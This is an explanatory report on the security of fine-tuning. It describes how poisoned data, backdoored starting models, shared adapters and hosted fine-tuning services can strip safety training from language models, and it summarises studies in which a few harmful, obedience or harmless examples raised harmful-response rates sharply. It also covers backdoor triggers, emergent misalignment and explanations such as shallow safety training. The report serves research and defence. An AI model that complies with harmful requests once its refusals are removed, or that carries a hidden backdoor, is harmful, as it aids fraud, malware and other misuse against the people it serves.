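# The security of fine-tuning and transfer learning

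## How fine-tuning works and where an attacker can enter

Fine-tuning means training an already trained AI model further on a smaller dataset. Companies, researchers and individual developers use it to adapt a general model to a narrower job, such as answering questions about a firm's products or reading radiological images. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, a leading general model now costs hundreds of millions of US dollars to develop from scratch. Fine-tuning an existing one costs a small fraction of that.

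Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output. This happens after the developer has trained, tested and approved the model. It can weaken the developer's protections, add harmful behaviour that the model did not have before, or carry flaws from the original model into a new product. Attackers cause some of this damage, but people also cause it accidentally when they fine-tune a model for an ordinary purpose, such as improving a customer-service assistant.

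### How a model gets its weights

Most current AI models are neural networks, which pass their input through layers of simple processing units. Each connection between units has a strength, called a weight. During training, an algorithm repeatedly measures the model's mistakes and adjusts the weights to reduce them. In a network for images, the first layers typically learn to detect edges and basic shapes, and deeper layers learn to combine these into faces or objects, without anyone writing the rules by hand. A language model's vocabulary, programming skill and tendency to refuse certain requests all come from the same set of weights, and no separate part of the model file holds its rules of conduct.

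Developers of large language models set these numbers in stages. In pre-training, the model processes billions or trillions of examples over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. This produces a base model, which is good at predicting what comes next in a text but does not reliably follow instructions or refuse dangerous ones. In post-training, developers give the model good answers to imitate, reward answers that people prefer and penalise the rest. Safety training is the part of post-training that teaches a model to refuse harmful requests and behave as its developer intends.

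A customer's fine-tuning comes after all that and adjusts the same weights again. Nothing in the model file protects the effects of safety training from these later changes. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, warns in its taxonomy of attacks on machine learning that attackers can later target safety training to recover harmful capabilities it suppressed.

### Reusing a model for a new task

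Transfer learning, which predates chatbots, means building a model for a new task by reusing the weights of one trained for another. Fine-tuning is its most common form. The starting model supplies the weights, and the fine-tuned model is the result. Older papers, such as *Security of Deep Learning Methodologies* (Rezaei and Liu, 2019), call them the teacher and the student.

*How transferable are features in deep neural networks?* (Yosinski, Clune and colleagues, 2014) describes the classic procedure. The developer copies the first few layers of the starting model, gives the remaining layers random weights, and trains those on the new task. The developer can freeze the copied layers, so that training doesn't change them, or train them along with the rest. Freezing makes sense when the new dataset is small, because a model with many adjustable weights would memorise it.

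The procedure relies on early layers being general and late layers being task-specific. To measure this, Yosinski and colleagues split ImageNet's 1,000 image categories into two random halves, trained an eight-layer network on each, and copied layers from one network to the other. The first two layers transferred almost perfectly. Performance fell slightly at the third layer and more clearly from the fourth to the seventh, partly because the later features suited the original task and partly because neighbouring layers had adapted to each other and worked less well when separated.

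When the copied layers also kept learning, the new networks were on average 1.6% more accurate than networks trained only on the new task, even after 450,000 further training steps. Yosinski and colleagues had not expected the effects of the first dataset to survive so much retraining. A flaw in the starting model may survive for the same reason. Rezaei and Liu point out that the copied layers remain close to the publicly available original even after a developer retrains the whole network.

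With language models, developers usually keep every layer and continue training from where the previous developer stopped.

### What the training rewards

In supervised fine-tuning, each training example contains the answer that the model should learn to give. Suppose there are $m$ examples. Each has a system prompt $s_i$ (standing instructions from whoever deploys the model), a user's message $u_i$ and a target answer $a_i$. The starting model has weights $\theta$, and training looks for a change $\Delta\theta$ to add to them. In the notation of Qi, Zeng and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Tuning Aligned Language Models Compromises Safety*, with the sign turned round so that higher is better, the objective is:

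$$\max_{\Delta\theta} \; \sum_{i=1}^{m} \log p\left(a_i \mid s_i, u_i;\; \theta + \Delta\theta\right)$$

Fine-tuning looks for the weight change that makes the target answers as likely as possible, given the instructions and messages that precede them. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, so the probability of a whole answer is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before. Taking the logarithm turns that product into a sum and gives the most weight to answers to which the model assigns a low probability. Raising an answer's probability from 1% to 50% raises its logarithm from about −4.6 to −0.7, while going from 50% to 100% adds only another 0.7.

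The formula has no term for anything outside the dataset, so a model can stop refusing harmful requests while its training score keeps improving, unless the trainer adds something to the objective or the data to prevent this. Qi and colleagues also note that large networks can fit almost any data, including examples with random labels. Someone who supplies the training data can therefore make the model learn almost any examples they choose.

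Reinforcement fine-tuning replaces the fixed answers with a score. In OpenAI's developer guide, *Reinforcement fine-tuning*, the customer supplies tasks and a grader, a program that assigns a number to each response. The model writes several responses to each task, the grader scores them, and training shifts the weights to make high-scoring responses more likely. Microsoft's *Reinforcement fine tuning* describes the same loop. *Bait* (Huang, Balashankar and colleagues, 2026) gives a simplified version of the arithmetic for one common method, which subtracts the group's average score from each response's score and divides by the spread of the group. The result determines how strongly training reinforces or discourages that response. If four responses score 1, 1, 0 and 0, the first two become more likely and the last two less so. If all four score the same, the model learns nothing from that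 task.

Reinforcement fine-tuning changes what a provider can inspect. A supervised dataset shows the behaviour the customer wants. In reinforcement fine-tuning, the model writes the answers itself, and the grader encodes what the customer wants. OpenAI's customers submit the grader with the job, so OpenAI can read it. On Tinker, the commercial training service that Huang and colleagues studied, scoring runs in the customer's own environment, and the provider receives only the tasks and the scores.

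### Adapters and LoRA

Full fine-tuning can change every weight, so each fine-tuned model is as large as the starting model. An adapter avoids this by using a small file of added weights to change the model's behaviour without replacing the original ones. The most common kind is LoRA, short for low-rank adaptation, which Hu, Shen and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in *LoRA* (2021).

A layer's weights form one or more rectangular tables of numbers, or matrices. LoRA leaves the original matrix $W_0$ frozen and learns two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$, whose product is the change:

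$$W = W_0 + BA$$

A matrix with 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns has 4,096 × 4,096 = 16,777,216 entries. The adapter's rank is the thickness of its two thin matrices, $B$ and $A$. At rank 8, $B$ is 4,096 × 8 and $A$ is 8 × 4,096, so each has 32,768 entries. Together they have 65,536, or 0.39% as many as the original matrix. In general, the count is the rank multiplied by the sum of the layer's inputs and outputs. *Bayesian Low-rank Adaptation for Large Language Models* (2023) sets out this count with the same dimensions.

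A small adapter can still have a large effect. Multiplying the thin matrices together gives a full table of 4,096 by 4,096, so the adapter can change all 16.8 million entries. The low rank restricts only the pattern of these changes. Hu and colleagues found that a rank of one or two could be enough to adapt GPT-3, a language model with 175 billion weights.

Adapters spread widely because they save so much storage. In the LoRA paper's GPT-3 example, the file to save for each new task shrank from 350 gigabytes to 35 megabytes, so a hundred adapted versions would need about 354 gigabytes instead of 35 terabytes. Users can swap one adapter for another, or merge an adapter into the model by adding $BA$ to the original matrix and saving the result. The merged file has the same shape as the original, so no one can tell from its size or structure that it has been changed.

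### Getting access to the weights

One of the two main ways to fine-tune a model is to start with an open-weight model, whose weights anyone can download and change. The person who downloads it chooses the data, the training method and any safeguards, without the developer's involvement. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* stresses that developers cannot recall such a model after releasing it.

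In hosted fine-tuning, the customer uploads data, and the provider trains and runs the model. The provider usually doesn't release the weights, and the customer uses the model through the provider's interface. *Surgery* (2026), which proposes a protective training method for such services, concludes that this makes the provider completely responsible for safety. That is a strong conclusion, since the customer also decides what to upload and where to use the model, but only the provider can see and control the training.

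OpenAI is winding down its fine-tuning platform. New users can no longer join, existing users can start jobs only for the coming months, and models already fine-tuned will stay available until OpenAI retires their base models. The risks of hosted fine-tuning will remain after the platform closes, because Tinker and similar services give customers more control over training than older services did.

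### Why fine-tuning is a separate problem from prompting

Much of the public discussion of AI misuse concerns jailbreaks, which are prompts that get a model to ignore its restrictions. NIST distinguishes these attacks from fine-tuning by what the attacker controls. Someone with "query access" can only send inputs to the model, while someone with "model control" can modify its weights, through a public fine-tuning service or an open-weight release. NIST calls removing refusals in this way "fine-tuning circumvention". *Security in the Fine-Tuning Lifecycle of Large Language Models* (Li, Liu et al., 2026) makes the same distinction and excludes prompt-only attacks from its survey. *AI Security in the Foundation Model Era* (Wang and Luan, 2026) groups poisoning, harmful fine-tuning and jailbreaks together because data compromises a model in each of them, but it also treats them as separate attacks.

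A jailbreak affects one conversation and leaves the model's weights unchanged, so the next user gets the same model. Fine-tuning changes the weights, which affects every later conversation until someone restores the original ones. An attacker therefore does not need a new trick for each request. A deployer can also influence every conversation by placing the same system prompt before each one, but deleting that prompt restores the original behaviour.

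Fine-tuning also undermines earlier safety tests. These tests often measure the harmful-response rate, the share of harmful test requests that a model answers instead of refusing, which many papers call the attack success rate. A low rate is evidence about the weights that were tested, but fine-tuning changes those weights, so the published result no longer describes the model in use. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) repeated the same fine-tuning on the same data and varied only the random seed, the number that fixes the chance elements of training. The resulting models still differed in their safety scores. A test of one fine-tuned model is therefore imperfect evidence even about another model fine-tuned in the same way on the same data.

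Developers designed most protections with prompting in mind. Qi and colleagues argue that safety training may work when users can only prompt a model, but does not necessarily cover users who can train it. Some protections sit outside the weights, such as filters that block harmful inputs or outputs. A provider can keep these running around a fine-tuned model on its own servers, but someone who runs a downloaded model can leave them out.

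### Four entry points

A threat model describes who might attack a system, what they can see and change, and what they want. Li and colleagues identify four kinds of access that let an attacker influence a fine-tuned model, and the table below adapts their scheme.

| Entry point | Attacker | Victim | What the attacker can see and change | Who could stop it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Training data | A contributor to a dataset, or someone who controls a source from which it draws | The organisation that trains on the data, and its users | Can add or alter some examples; usually cannot see or change the weights | The dataset's publisher; the organisation that trains on it |
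| Starting model | Someone who publishes a tampered model for others to build on | Developers who fine-tune it, and their users | Can see and change all the weights before release; has no control over later fine-tuning | The site that distributes the model; the developer who selects it |
| Adapter or model file | Someone who shares a harmful adapter or a finished fine-tuned model | Anyone who loads or merges the file, and their users | Controls everything in the file; cannot see the system where it ends up | The sharing site; the person who installs the file |
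| Hosted interface | A customer of a fine-tuning service | The provider, and people whom the resulting model helps to harm | Can choose the data, or the tasks and grader, and read the model's answers; cannot see the weights | The provider, before, during or after training |

Most published attacks assume that the attacker controls some of the training data, which is also the easiest kind of access to get. Li and colleagues note that organisations often collect instruction data from crowdworkers or open communities and struggle to vet it. According to NIST, some publishers of larger datasets distribute them as lists of web addresses, so an attacker who buys one of the listed domains can replace its content.

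Attackers differ in what they know as well as what they control. The publisher of a tampered starting model may not know what task victims will train it for, what settings they will use, or whether they will use a defence. Experiments that give the attacker this knowledge describe a more dangerous attacker than many real ones, which makes results from different papers hard to compare.

Defenders are also limited in what they can inspect. The provider of a hosted service can examine the data, the weights and the outputs. A developer who downloads a model has the weights but seldom a full record of how they were produced. A customer of a hosted service can usually only send test prompts and read the answers, which makes it hard to check a suspicion that a purchased dataset contained something malicious.

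A person who downloads an open-weight model and removes its refusals does not fit neatly into the table. This attacker needs no entry point because the developer has already released the weights, and no one else can block the training run. Any protection has to be built into the weights before release. Researchers use the term tamper resistance for how well a model's protections survive deliberate changes to its weights or internal activity.

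### Who harms whom

Entry points are the places where damage can get in. Who intends the damage and whom it hurts are separate questions, and their answers determine which remedies could work.

A customer may set out to defeat the provider's safeguards. *Antibody* (2026) describes the usual setting, in which the provider safety-trains a model and offers it for fine-tuning, the customer submits a dataset, and the provider trains the model on it. Studies of this setting generally assume that the dataset mixes harmful examples with ordinary ones, and *Surgery* also assumes that the provider cannot separate the two. That assumption is pessimistic, since providers do screen uploads, but it is a reasonable way to test what training methods can achieve when screening fails. Screening can also wrongly flag harmless fine-tuning jobs, and the share of harmless jobs it flags is its false positive rate.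 A customer who is trying to defeat the safeguards will adapt to whatever checks they find, but the provider can close their account.

A third party may instead attack a customer who wants a safe and useful model, and the attack depends on the customer not noticing it. The attacker can poison a dataset by adding training examples that give the model behaviour its trainer does not want. The attacker can also use a backdoor, which is misbehaviour that appears only when the input contains a trigger the attacker chose. A model with a backdoor can pass ordinary tests because they do not contain the trigger, and NIST cites research in which backdoors in a starting model survived later fine-tuning. The customer and the provider both want to prevent these attacks, so the customer has good reason to let the provider inspect the data, and closing the customer's account would not help.

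Finally, fine-tuning can make a model less safe even without an attacker. Qi and colleagues found that fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless datasets could weaken a model's refusals, though less than deliberate attacks did. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples, such as insecure computer code, can lead to broad misbehaviour, known as emergent misalignment, and those examples can come from a careless data collector as well as a malicious one. A badly designed grader can have a similar effect in reinforcement fine-tuning. Huang and colleagues explicitly consider customers who cause the loss of safety by accident.

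Checks for malicious customers or harmful text are poorly suited to this last case, because there may be neither. Someone has to test the fine-tuned model again, but the person best placed to do so often sees no reason to. Fraser and colleagues think most well-intentioned developers probably do not know that fine-tuning has made their model less safe. Qi and colleagues give the example of a school that turns a well-protected model into a tutor for teenagers, trusts the original safety training, and puts a chatbot into classrooms that will produce material far outside its lessons.

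## Evidence that fine-tuning removes safety training

Much of the research on this question builds on experiments that Qi and colleagues published in October 2023. They fine-tuned two of the leading chat models of the time: Llama-2-7b-Chat, an open-weight model from Meta with 7 billion weights, and GPT-3.5 Turbo, which OpenAI offered through its hosted fine-tuning service. Later studies tested newer and larger models. Deliberate attempts to remove refusals still succeeded, while the effect of fine-tuning on ordinary, harmless data ranged from a severe loss of safety to no loss.

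### The 2023 experiments

Qi and colleagues collected 330 harmful requests, 30 in each of 11 categories drawn from the uses that OpenAI and Meta prohibit, such as malware, fraud and hate speech. They left out a few prohibited uses, including medical diagnosis and tailored legal advice, because OpenAI's models already answered most such requests. The test therefore concentrates on subjects where fine-tuning could remove existing refusals.

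GPT-4 scored each answer from 1 (the model declines) to 5 (the model carries out the request in full), given the request and the developer's usage policy. The harmful-response rate in this study is the share of answers that scored 5, so vague or hedged answers do not count as harmful. Four of the researchers also scored 400 answers by hand. When they reduced the scale to "harmful" or "not harmful", their agreement with GPT-4 was 0.79 on Cohen's kappa, where 0 means agreement by chance and 1 means perfect agreement.

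The experiments used data at three levels of risk: openly harmful data, data that only teaches obedience, and ordinary harmless data. The table gives the harmful-response rate before and after fine-tuning. For the obedience data, the rate after fine-tuning is the highest among several lengths of training.

| Fine-tuning data | GPT-3.5 Turbo | Llama-2-7b-Chat |
|---|---|---|
| 10 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 88.8% | 0.3% → 50.0% |
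| 100 openly harmful examples | 1.8% → 91.8% | 0.3% → 80.0% |
| 10 examples that teach obedience | 0% → 87.3% | 0% → 72.1% |
| Alpaca (harmless instructions and answers) | 5.5% → 31.8% | 0.3% → 16.1% |
| Dolly (harmless instructions and answers) | 4.5% → 23.9% | 0.6% → 12.1% |
| LLaVA-Instruct (harmless questions about images) | not tested | 0% → 18.8% |

Fine-tuning GPT-3.5 Turbo on ten harmful examples, at a cost of less than $0.20, removed the refusals that developers had taught it with thousands or even millions of examples. None of the ten examples appeared in the test, so the model had learned to answer harmful requests in general rather than simply memorising a few forbidden answers.

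The obedience data taught the model to put following instructions ahead of everything else. It contained no harmful text, so a content filter had little to detect. The system prompt was the same before and after training, and the original models gave no harmful responses with it. The difference therefore came from the change in the weights, not the wording of the prompt.

Fine-tuning on Alpaca and Dolly, two widely used collections of everyday instructions and answers, had a smaller effect. But a rise from 5.5% to 31.8% is still serious for a customer who was not trying to alter the model's safety. The loss was also uneven, with both models becoming more willing to help with malware, economic harm, fraud and political campaigning than with other prohibited subjects.

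Other groups soon found the same weakness in other models, and Fraser and colleagues summarise three of these early studies. Yang and colleagues removed safeguards with 100 malicious examples while preserving the models' other abilities. Zhan and colleagues removed GPT-4's protections with 340 examples. Lermen and Rogers-Smith trained LoRA adapters for Mixtral-Instruct and for Llama 2-Chat models with up to 70 billion weights. The original models had refused all of the unsafe instructions, but the fine-tuned ones refused about 1%, so larger size evidently did not protect a model.

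### Deliberate removal on later models

By early 2025 the models were much more capable, and some providers screened the data that customers uploaded. In *Illusory Safety*, a study from the California research non-profit FAR.AI, Murphy, Garriga-Alonso and colleagues (2025) tested four fine-tunable models: OpenAI's GPT-4o, Anthropic's Claude 3 Haiku, Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro, and an open DeepSeek model with 70 billion weights.

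The researchers used StrongREJECT, a test that scores whether a model refuses and how specific and convincing its answers are. Before fine-tuning, the models refused almost every request, and the highest harmfulness score was 6%. Afterwards, all four scored above 80%. The researchers tried more than 30 versions of the attack, and even the request that models refused most often was answered seven times, so no type of harmful request in the test was still reliably refused.

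The providers' screening did not prevent these results, but the researchers thought a simple filter on the models' answers would have stopped this particular attack on the three hosted models.

In July, a fuller study, *Jailbreak-Tuning* (Murphy, Bowen and colleagues, 2025), added newer hosted models, including GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash. On StrongREJECT, which is scored from 0 to 1, its strongest attack came close to the maximum on nearly every model. Several strong jailbreak prompts, tested on models that had not been fine-tuned, scored below 0.6 on Gemini 2.0 Flash and below 0.5 on the other models, while the strongest fine-tuning attacks scored 0.8 or more. In several cases, newer models seemed easier to compromise than their predecessors.

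All of these attacks gave the model example answers to imitate. *GRP-Obliteration* (Russinovich, Cai and colleagues at Microsoft, 2026) showed that an attacker does not need any. It used reinforcement fine-tuning on a single harmful request, a fairly mild one that involved no violence, illegal activity or explicit content. The model wrote its own answers, and a grader rewarded those that complied.

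Safety weakened in all 15 models they tested, which came from the GPT-OSS, DeepSeek, Gemma, Llama, Ministral and Qwen families. The detailed results for GPT-OSS-20B, an open-weight model from OpenAI, show how far one request can reach:

| Safety test | Harmful-response rate before | After training on one request |
|---|---|---|
| SORRY-Bench | 13% | 93% |
| AdvBench | 0% | 94% |
| HarmBench | 0% | 96% |
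| JailbreakBench | 0% | 91% |
| StrongREJECT | 0% | 46% |

SORRY-Bench divides its requests into 44 categories. The original model refused requests in most of them, and the fine-tuned model complied across the whole range, including on subjects far from the training request. Russinovich and colleagues suggest that the training suppresses safety behaviour that many categories share.

These were open-weight models with 7 to 20 billion parameters, considerably smaller than the leading commercial systems. The researchers adjusted the training for each model family to avoid damaging the model's abilities. The results therefore show what a competent attacker with full control of the training can do. They do not measure how likely fine-tuning is to remove safety training by accident.

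According to Microsoft's own summary of the work, the same approach also removed protections from a safety-trained version of the image generator Stable Diffusion 2.1, using ten requests from one category. Microsoft adds that safety training still reduces harmful output in many real deployments, and it advises teams to test safety as well as ability whenever they adapt a model.

### Harmless fine-tuning on newer models

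Studies from 2025 and 2026 confirm that harmless data can weaken refusals, but they disagree about how much. Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) report one of the larger losses in *From Parameter Dynamics to Risk Scoring*. They fine-tuned Qwen3-8B, an open-weight model from Alibaba, on 5,000 examples from Dolly. A separate model rated the safety of its answers, and the rating fell from about 5.0 to below 1.0. This is not a harmful-response rate, so it is hard to compare with the percentages above. The rating slipped only to 4.0 early in training and then fell sharply, so a developer who checked safety early could have concluded that little was wrong.

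Murphy and colleagues saw much less damage to the same model in their July 2025 study. As a baseline for their attacks, they fine-tuned Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B on harmless data alone. Harmfulness stayed limited at all five learning rates and throughout five passes through the data. The two results do not necessarily conflict, because the two teams measured safety differently and used different data. Most of the harmless data in the July study came from book passages, whereas Dolly consists of instructions followed by direct answers. Together, the results show that it is too broad to say that harmless fine-tuning removes Qwen3-8B's safety training.

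Fine-tuning on very small datasets can also weaken safety training. In *When Safety Routing Breaks* (2026), the models answered none of the harmful requests in the *HEx-PHI* test set before fine-tuning. After training on 100 harmless examples, one model answered 83% of the requests. Selecting harmless examples whose effect on the weights conflicted less with safety training lowered the rate to 54.2%, but it stayed above 52% in every version of the experiment.

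Fine-tuning on data other than general instructions can also weaken safety training. *Unforgotten Safety* (2025) reports higher harmful-response rates in Llama-2-7B and Mistral-7B after fine-tuning on school mathematics, sentiment classification, and code. The increase was larger when the dataset also contained harmful examples. Li and colleagues also found in their own tests that entirely harmless examples could compromise models that had already learned to follow instructions, although the success of attacks in general depended heavily on the model.

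Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B-v0.3 on Alpaca and Dolly, and harmfulness rose substantially for every combination of model and dataset. The paper describes both models as instruction-tuned, but its links lead to the base versions. If the experiments used the base versions, part of the increase may come from the models learning to follow instructions of any kind, rather than from the loss of safety training.

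Fraser and colleagues' experiment on GPT-4o-mini is the clearest case of a model keeping its safety training. After they fine-tuned it on the same two datasets through OpenAI's service, the model answered fewer harmful requests than before. Two years earlier, GPT-3.5 Turbo had become much less safe when fine-tuned on versions of these datasets through the same service. They suspect that OpenAI had added safety measures during training or around the finished model, and the training log mentioned a safety evaluation. Although the result is good news about the service, it is weak evidence of what fine-tuning alone does to the weights.

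Developers who check only the quality of a fine-tuned image generator can miss the loss of its safety training. *SPQR* (2025) reports that harmless fine-tuning often maintained or improved image quality and how closely images matched the prompt, while harmful output returned.

### Why the measurements differ

Some of the disagreement reflects real differences between training runs, including differences in the datasets beyond their subject matter. Fraser and colleagues fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B on versions of Alpaca and Dolly in which the model's own answers replaced the originals. The questions and the training procedure stayed the same, but harmfulness rose far less, and on one dataset it fell at first. Training on unfamiliar answers therefore seems to cause most of the increase in harmfulness. They also cite earlier work by He and colleagues, who found that, among harmless examples, those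 containing lists, bullet points or mathematical formats tended to weaken safety the most.

Training settings also affect how much safety a model loses. The learning rate controls how far each update moves the weights, and the batch size is the number of examples used in each update. In the 2023 experiments on Alpaca, higher learning rates and smaller batches generally led to a greater loss of safety. Qi and colleagues suggest that larger and less stable updates moved the model further from its original behaviour. A developer who departs from the recommended settings may therefore see a greater loss of safety than in published results.

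The effect of longer training is less clear. When GPT-3.5 Turbo was fine-tuned on Alpaca, its harmful-response rate was 31.8% after one pass through the data, 27.3% after three and 23.0% after five. Qi and colleagues thought that the model had begun to overfit, or learn the training examples too closely, and that this also lowered the quality of its harmful answers. In later experiments by Fraser and colleagues, harmfulness either kept rising with longer training or levelled off.

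The system prompt used in a test can also change the result. Before any fine-tuning, GPT-3.5 Turbo's harmful-response rate ranged from 0% to 5.5%, depending on which dataset's system prompt the researchers used. They kept the prompt the same before and after fine-tuning to make the comparison fair. A product that uses a different prompt may behave differently from the model in the test.

The measured rate of harmful answers can depend more on the choice of judge than on anything else. Qi and colleagues used several tools to judge the same answers from fine-tuned versions of GPT-3.5 Turbo, and the table shows the share each tool marked as harmful.

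| Judge | After 100 harmful examples | After one pass through Alpaca |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, score of 5 | 91.8% | 31.8% |
| Search for typical refusal phrases | 90.9% | 44.6% |
| OpenAI's moderation tool | 10.3% | 1.8% |
| Perspective, a toxicity detector | 1.8% | 0.3% |

The last two tools mainly look for toxic or explicit language, so they can miss a polite, well-organised plan for a fraud. The phrase search treats any answer without a stock refusal as harmful, so it wrongly counts a forum post that the model turned into advice on responsible gambling. It also misses harmful instructions that end with a warning that the activity is illegal. The two better-performing judges give nearly the same results when a model has lost almost all its refusals, but their results differ by 13 percentage points on Alpaca, which makes accidental loss of refusals harder to measure than deliberate removal.

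Scores also vary by chance. When Fraser and colleagues changed only the random seed, Llama-3.2-1B's harmfulness score after four passes through Dolly ranged from 0.73 to 0.82. Repeated tests of a single fine-tuned model also gave different scores. Seeds and sampling could therefore explain a gap of a few points between two papers, but not a rise from near zero to 90% within one study that used the same test before and after fine-tuning.

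### Whether fewer refusals mean more ability to do harm

A high harmful-response rate shows that a model often complies with harmful requests, but its answers may still be too inaccurate or vague to cause real harm. Fine-tuning can even damage a model's abilities while removing its refusals.

Fine-tuning can make a model comply with more harmful requests without making its answers much more useful or toxic. During the February 2025 tests, Murphy and colleagues produced a version of the DeepSeek model that scored over 93% for harmfulness and refused only 1.7% of requests. But when they read its answers, they found that it had stopped reasoning through problems and that the answers had become much worse. They instead reported a lower-scoring version, after checking that it typically gave detailed responses. Fraser and colleagues found a milder mismatch when they measured the toxicity of answers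 to requests for hate speech. Llama-3.2-1B complied more often after fine-tuning on Dolly, but the average toxicity of its answers changed only slightly. Mistral's answers did become more toxic.

GPT-OSS-20B's harmful-response rate rose above 90% on four tests but only to 46% on StrongREJECT, which also scores the quality of an answer. Many of the model's new answers may have complied with the request without being very specific or convincing.

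Several studies therefore checked whether the models had kept their general abilities. Qi and colleagues used MT-Bench, which rates answers to varied everyday tasks from 1 to 10. GPT-3.5 Turbo scored 8.00 originally, 7.46 after training on 100 harmful examples, 6.62 after training on the obedience data, and 6.68 after training on Alpaca, a popular harmless dataset. The openly harmful data thus reduced general ability less than Alpaca did. On a set of legal tasks, the model trained on harmful examples did better at some that required free-form answers and worse at yes-or-no and multiple-choice questions.

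In their July study, Murphy and colleagues tested four OpenAI models on 570 questions from MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering 57 subjects. GPT-4.1 mini lost accuracy under every kind of fine-tuning, while the other three performed about as well as before under the strongest attacks. Russinovich and colleagues ran six ability tests on each of their 15 models. They also multiplied each model's harmful-response rate by the share of ability it retained, so that lost ability would lower the score. The one-request attack averaged 79% on this measure. GPT-OSS-20B's score on school mathematics rose from 79% to 82%, but its score on following precise instructions fell from 69% to 59%.

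The objection therefore holds for some individual models but is not a general defence. Attackers can remove refusals while keeping most of the model's usefulness. The evidence on accidental loss of safety training is more limited, because many of those studies test safety more carefully than ability.

None of these ability tests shows that a harmful answer would work. Murphy and colleagues acknowledge that StrongREJECT can detect a direct and clear answer but does not check whether it is correct or complete, and that MMLU provides little information about dangerous skills. Researchers cannot try out harmful instructions, and a detailed public test of dangerous knowledge could itself serve as a guide.

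Removing refusals mainly exposes abilities the model already had, so the danger depends on its capabilities. In February 2025, Murphy and colleagues judged that models could contribute to harm but did not yet pose a threat extremely different from those that existed without AI. They expected this to change as models improved. They recommended that developers test for dangerous abilities both before and after safety training, and assess the risk of releasing any fine-tunable model as if it would never refuse.

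## Why safety training is lost so easily

Researchers have proposed five main explanations for why a short fine-tuning run can undo safety training, and each suggests a different defence. For example, if a few bad examples cause the problem, a provider can filter them out, but if the model has forgotten how to refuse, the provider has to keep training it on examples of refusals.

### Forgetting

Neural networks tend to lose old skills as they learn new ones, a problem known as catastrophic forgetting. Refusals are vulnerable to it because the fine-tuning objective has no term for them. *Unforgotten Safety* treats safety training as the first task a model learns and fine-tuning on the customer's data as the second.

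If forgetting is the cause, adding the missing term should prevent much of the loss. In *Preserving Safety During Sequential Fine-Tuning*, Ruellan and Benavides-Prado (2026) trained Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B to write code, summarise German texts and answer science questions, one task after another. Across six orderings of the tasks, both models answered more harmful requests after training than before. The researchers then added a term that penalised the model for departing from its original predictions on 500 stored examples. With this term, Mistral's harmful-response rate ended an average of 5.4 percentage points below its original level.

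Forgetting does not explain why refusals disappear so much faster than other abilities. In *When Safety Routing Breaks*, fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples raised Llama-3.1-8B's harmful-response rate from 6.2% to 75.4%. The same number of examples only lowered a science-trained version's score on science questions from 90.9% to 77.4%. The two measures are not directly comparable, but the gap is wide. After 5,000 examples, the model's score on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam, had also fallen from 68.6% to 28.0%, close to the 25% expected from guessing.

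Generic forgetting also poorly explains the effect of deliberately harmful data, which contradict the safety training rather than just omit it. *RefusalGuard* (2026) tracked Llama-3.1-8B during fine-tuning on ten harmful examples and found that the updates directly altered the internal directions associated with refusal. It concludes that generic forgetting alone does not adequately explain the loss.

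### Shallow safety training

By the chain rule of probability, the probability of an answer $y$ to a request $x$ is the product of its tokens' probabilities:

$$p(y \mid x) = p(y_1 \mid x)\; p(y_2 \mid x, y_1)\; p(y_3 \mid x, y_1, y_2) \cdots$$

Safety training can make harmful answers very unlikely just by making the model less likely to open its reply with a compliant word. Suppose a model opens its reply to a harmful request this way 1% of the time, and gives a harmful answer after 90% of those openings. The overall chance of a harmful answer is then 0.01 × 0.9, or 0.9%. If fine-tuning raises the chance of a compliant opening to 60% and changes nothing else, the overall chance rises to 54%. If safety training had also reduced the chance of a harmful answer after a compliant opening to 5%, the overall chance after the same fine-tuning would be only 3%.

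An even smaller shift can be enough when a system always picks the most likely token. If a refusal and a compliant opening are almost equally likely, moving two percentage points of probability from the refusal to the compliant opening can change the entire answer.

Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024), in *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, argue that most safety training mainly changes the first few tokens of a model's answers. Llama-2-7B-Chat began 96.1% of its answers to a set of harmful requests with one of two stock refusal phrases. Over the course of a harmful answer, its token predictions differed from those of the base model, which had no safety training, far more in the first few tokens than later on. The base model gave harmful answers to 68.6% of the requests. When the researchers began its answers with a refusal phrase, the rate fell to between 2.1%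 and 16.4%, depending on the phrase.

The usual training methods do little to teach a model anything deeper than opening with a refusal. People who write example answers do not start explaining a crime and then refuse halfway through. In reinforcement learning, a model that has learned to open with a refusal rarely produces a harmful opening, so training rarely penalises what would come after one.

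Fine-tuning changes the model's predictions most at these opening tokens, because the safety-trained model gives a compliant opening a very low probability, which makes the training error and the resulting correction largest there. When Qi and colleagues trained Llama-2-7B-Chat on 100 harmful examples, its harmful-response rate rose from 1.5% to 22.4% after two weight updates, 76.4% after four and 87.9% after six. They repeated the attack with a constraint that kept predictions for the first five tokens close to the original model's, and the final rate was 4.6%, compared with 88.9% without the constraint. This is strong evidence that the opening tokens matter, because the researchers directly controlled how much those predictions could change.

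In a second experiment, the team trained the same model to return to a refusal even after starting a harmful answer. When given the first 40 tokens of a harmful answer, the retrained model continued it in 4.5% of cases, compared with 57.0% for the original. It also lost less safety during harmless fine-tuning. But fine-tuning on harmful data could still break its safety training, which should not have happened if shallowness were the whole problem.

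Those measurements come from older models, though *ShallowDefend* (2026) still describes the safety training of current models as shallow. Other training methods can affect later parts of an answer too. *SAVeR$^2$* (2026), which trains models to reason about safety, reports that this training changed the models' predictions on safety questions well beyond the first tokens.

### Conflicting examples

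A third explanation puts the blame on particular training examples. Each example pushes the weights in some direction, and a harmless example can happen to push them the same way as a harmful one. For a single small training step, the effect of one example on another is approximately

$$\ell(z';\theta) - \ell(z';\theta') \approx \eta \,\big\langle \nabla \ell(z;\theta),\, \nabla \ell(z';\theta) \big\rangle$$

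Here $z$ is the harmless training example, $z'$ is a harmful answer, and $\ell$ is the model's error on each. The step changes the weights from $\theta$ to $\theta'$ with learning rate $\eta$. The gradient $\nabla \ell$ gives the direction in weight space that increases the error fastest. If the two gradients point in similar directions, the right-hand side is positive, and training on the harmless example makes the harmful answer more likely.

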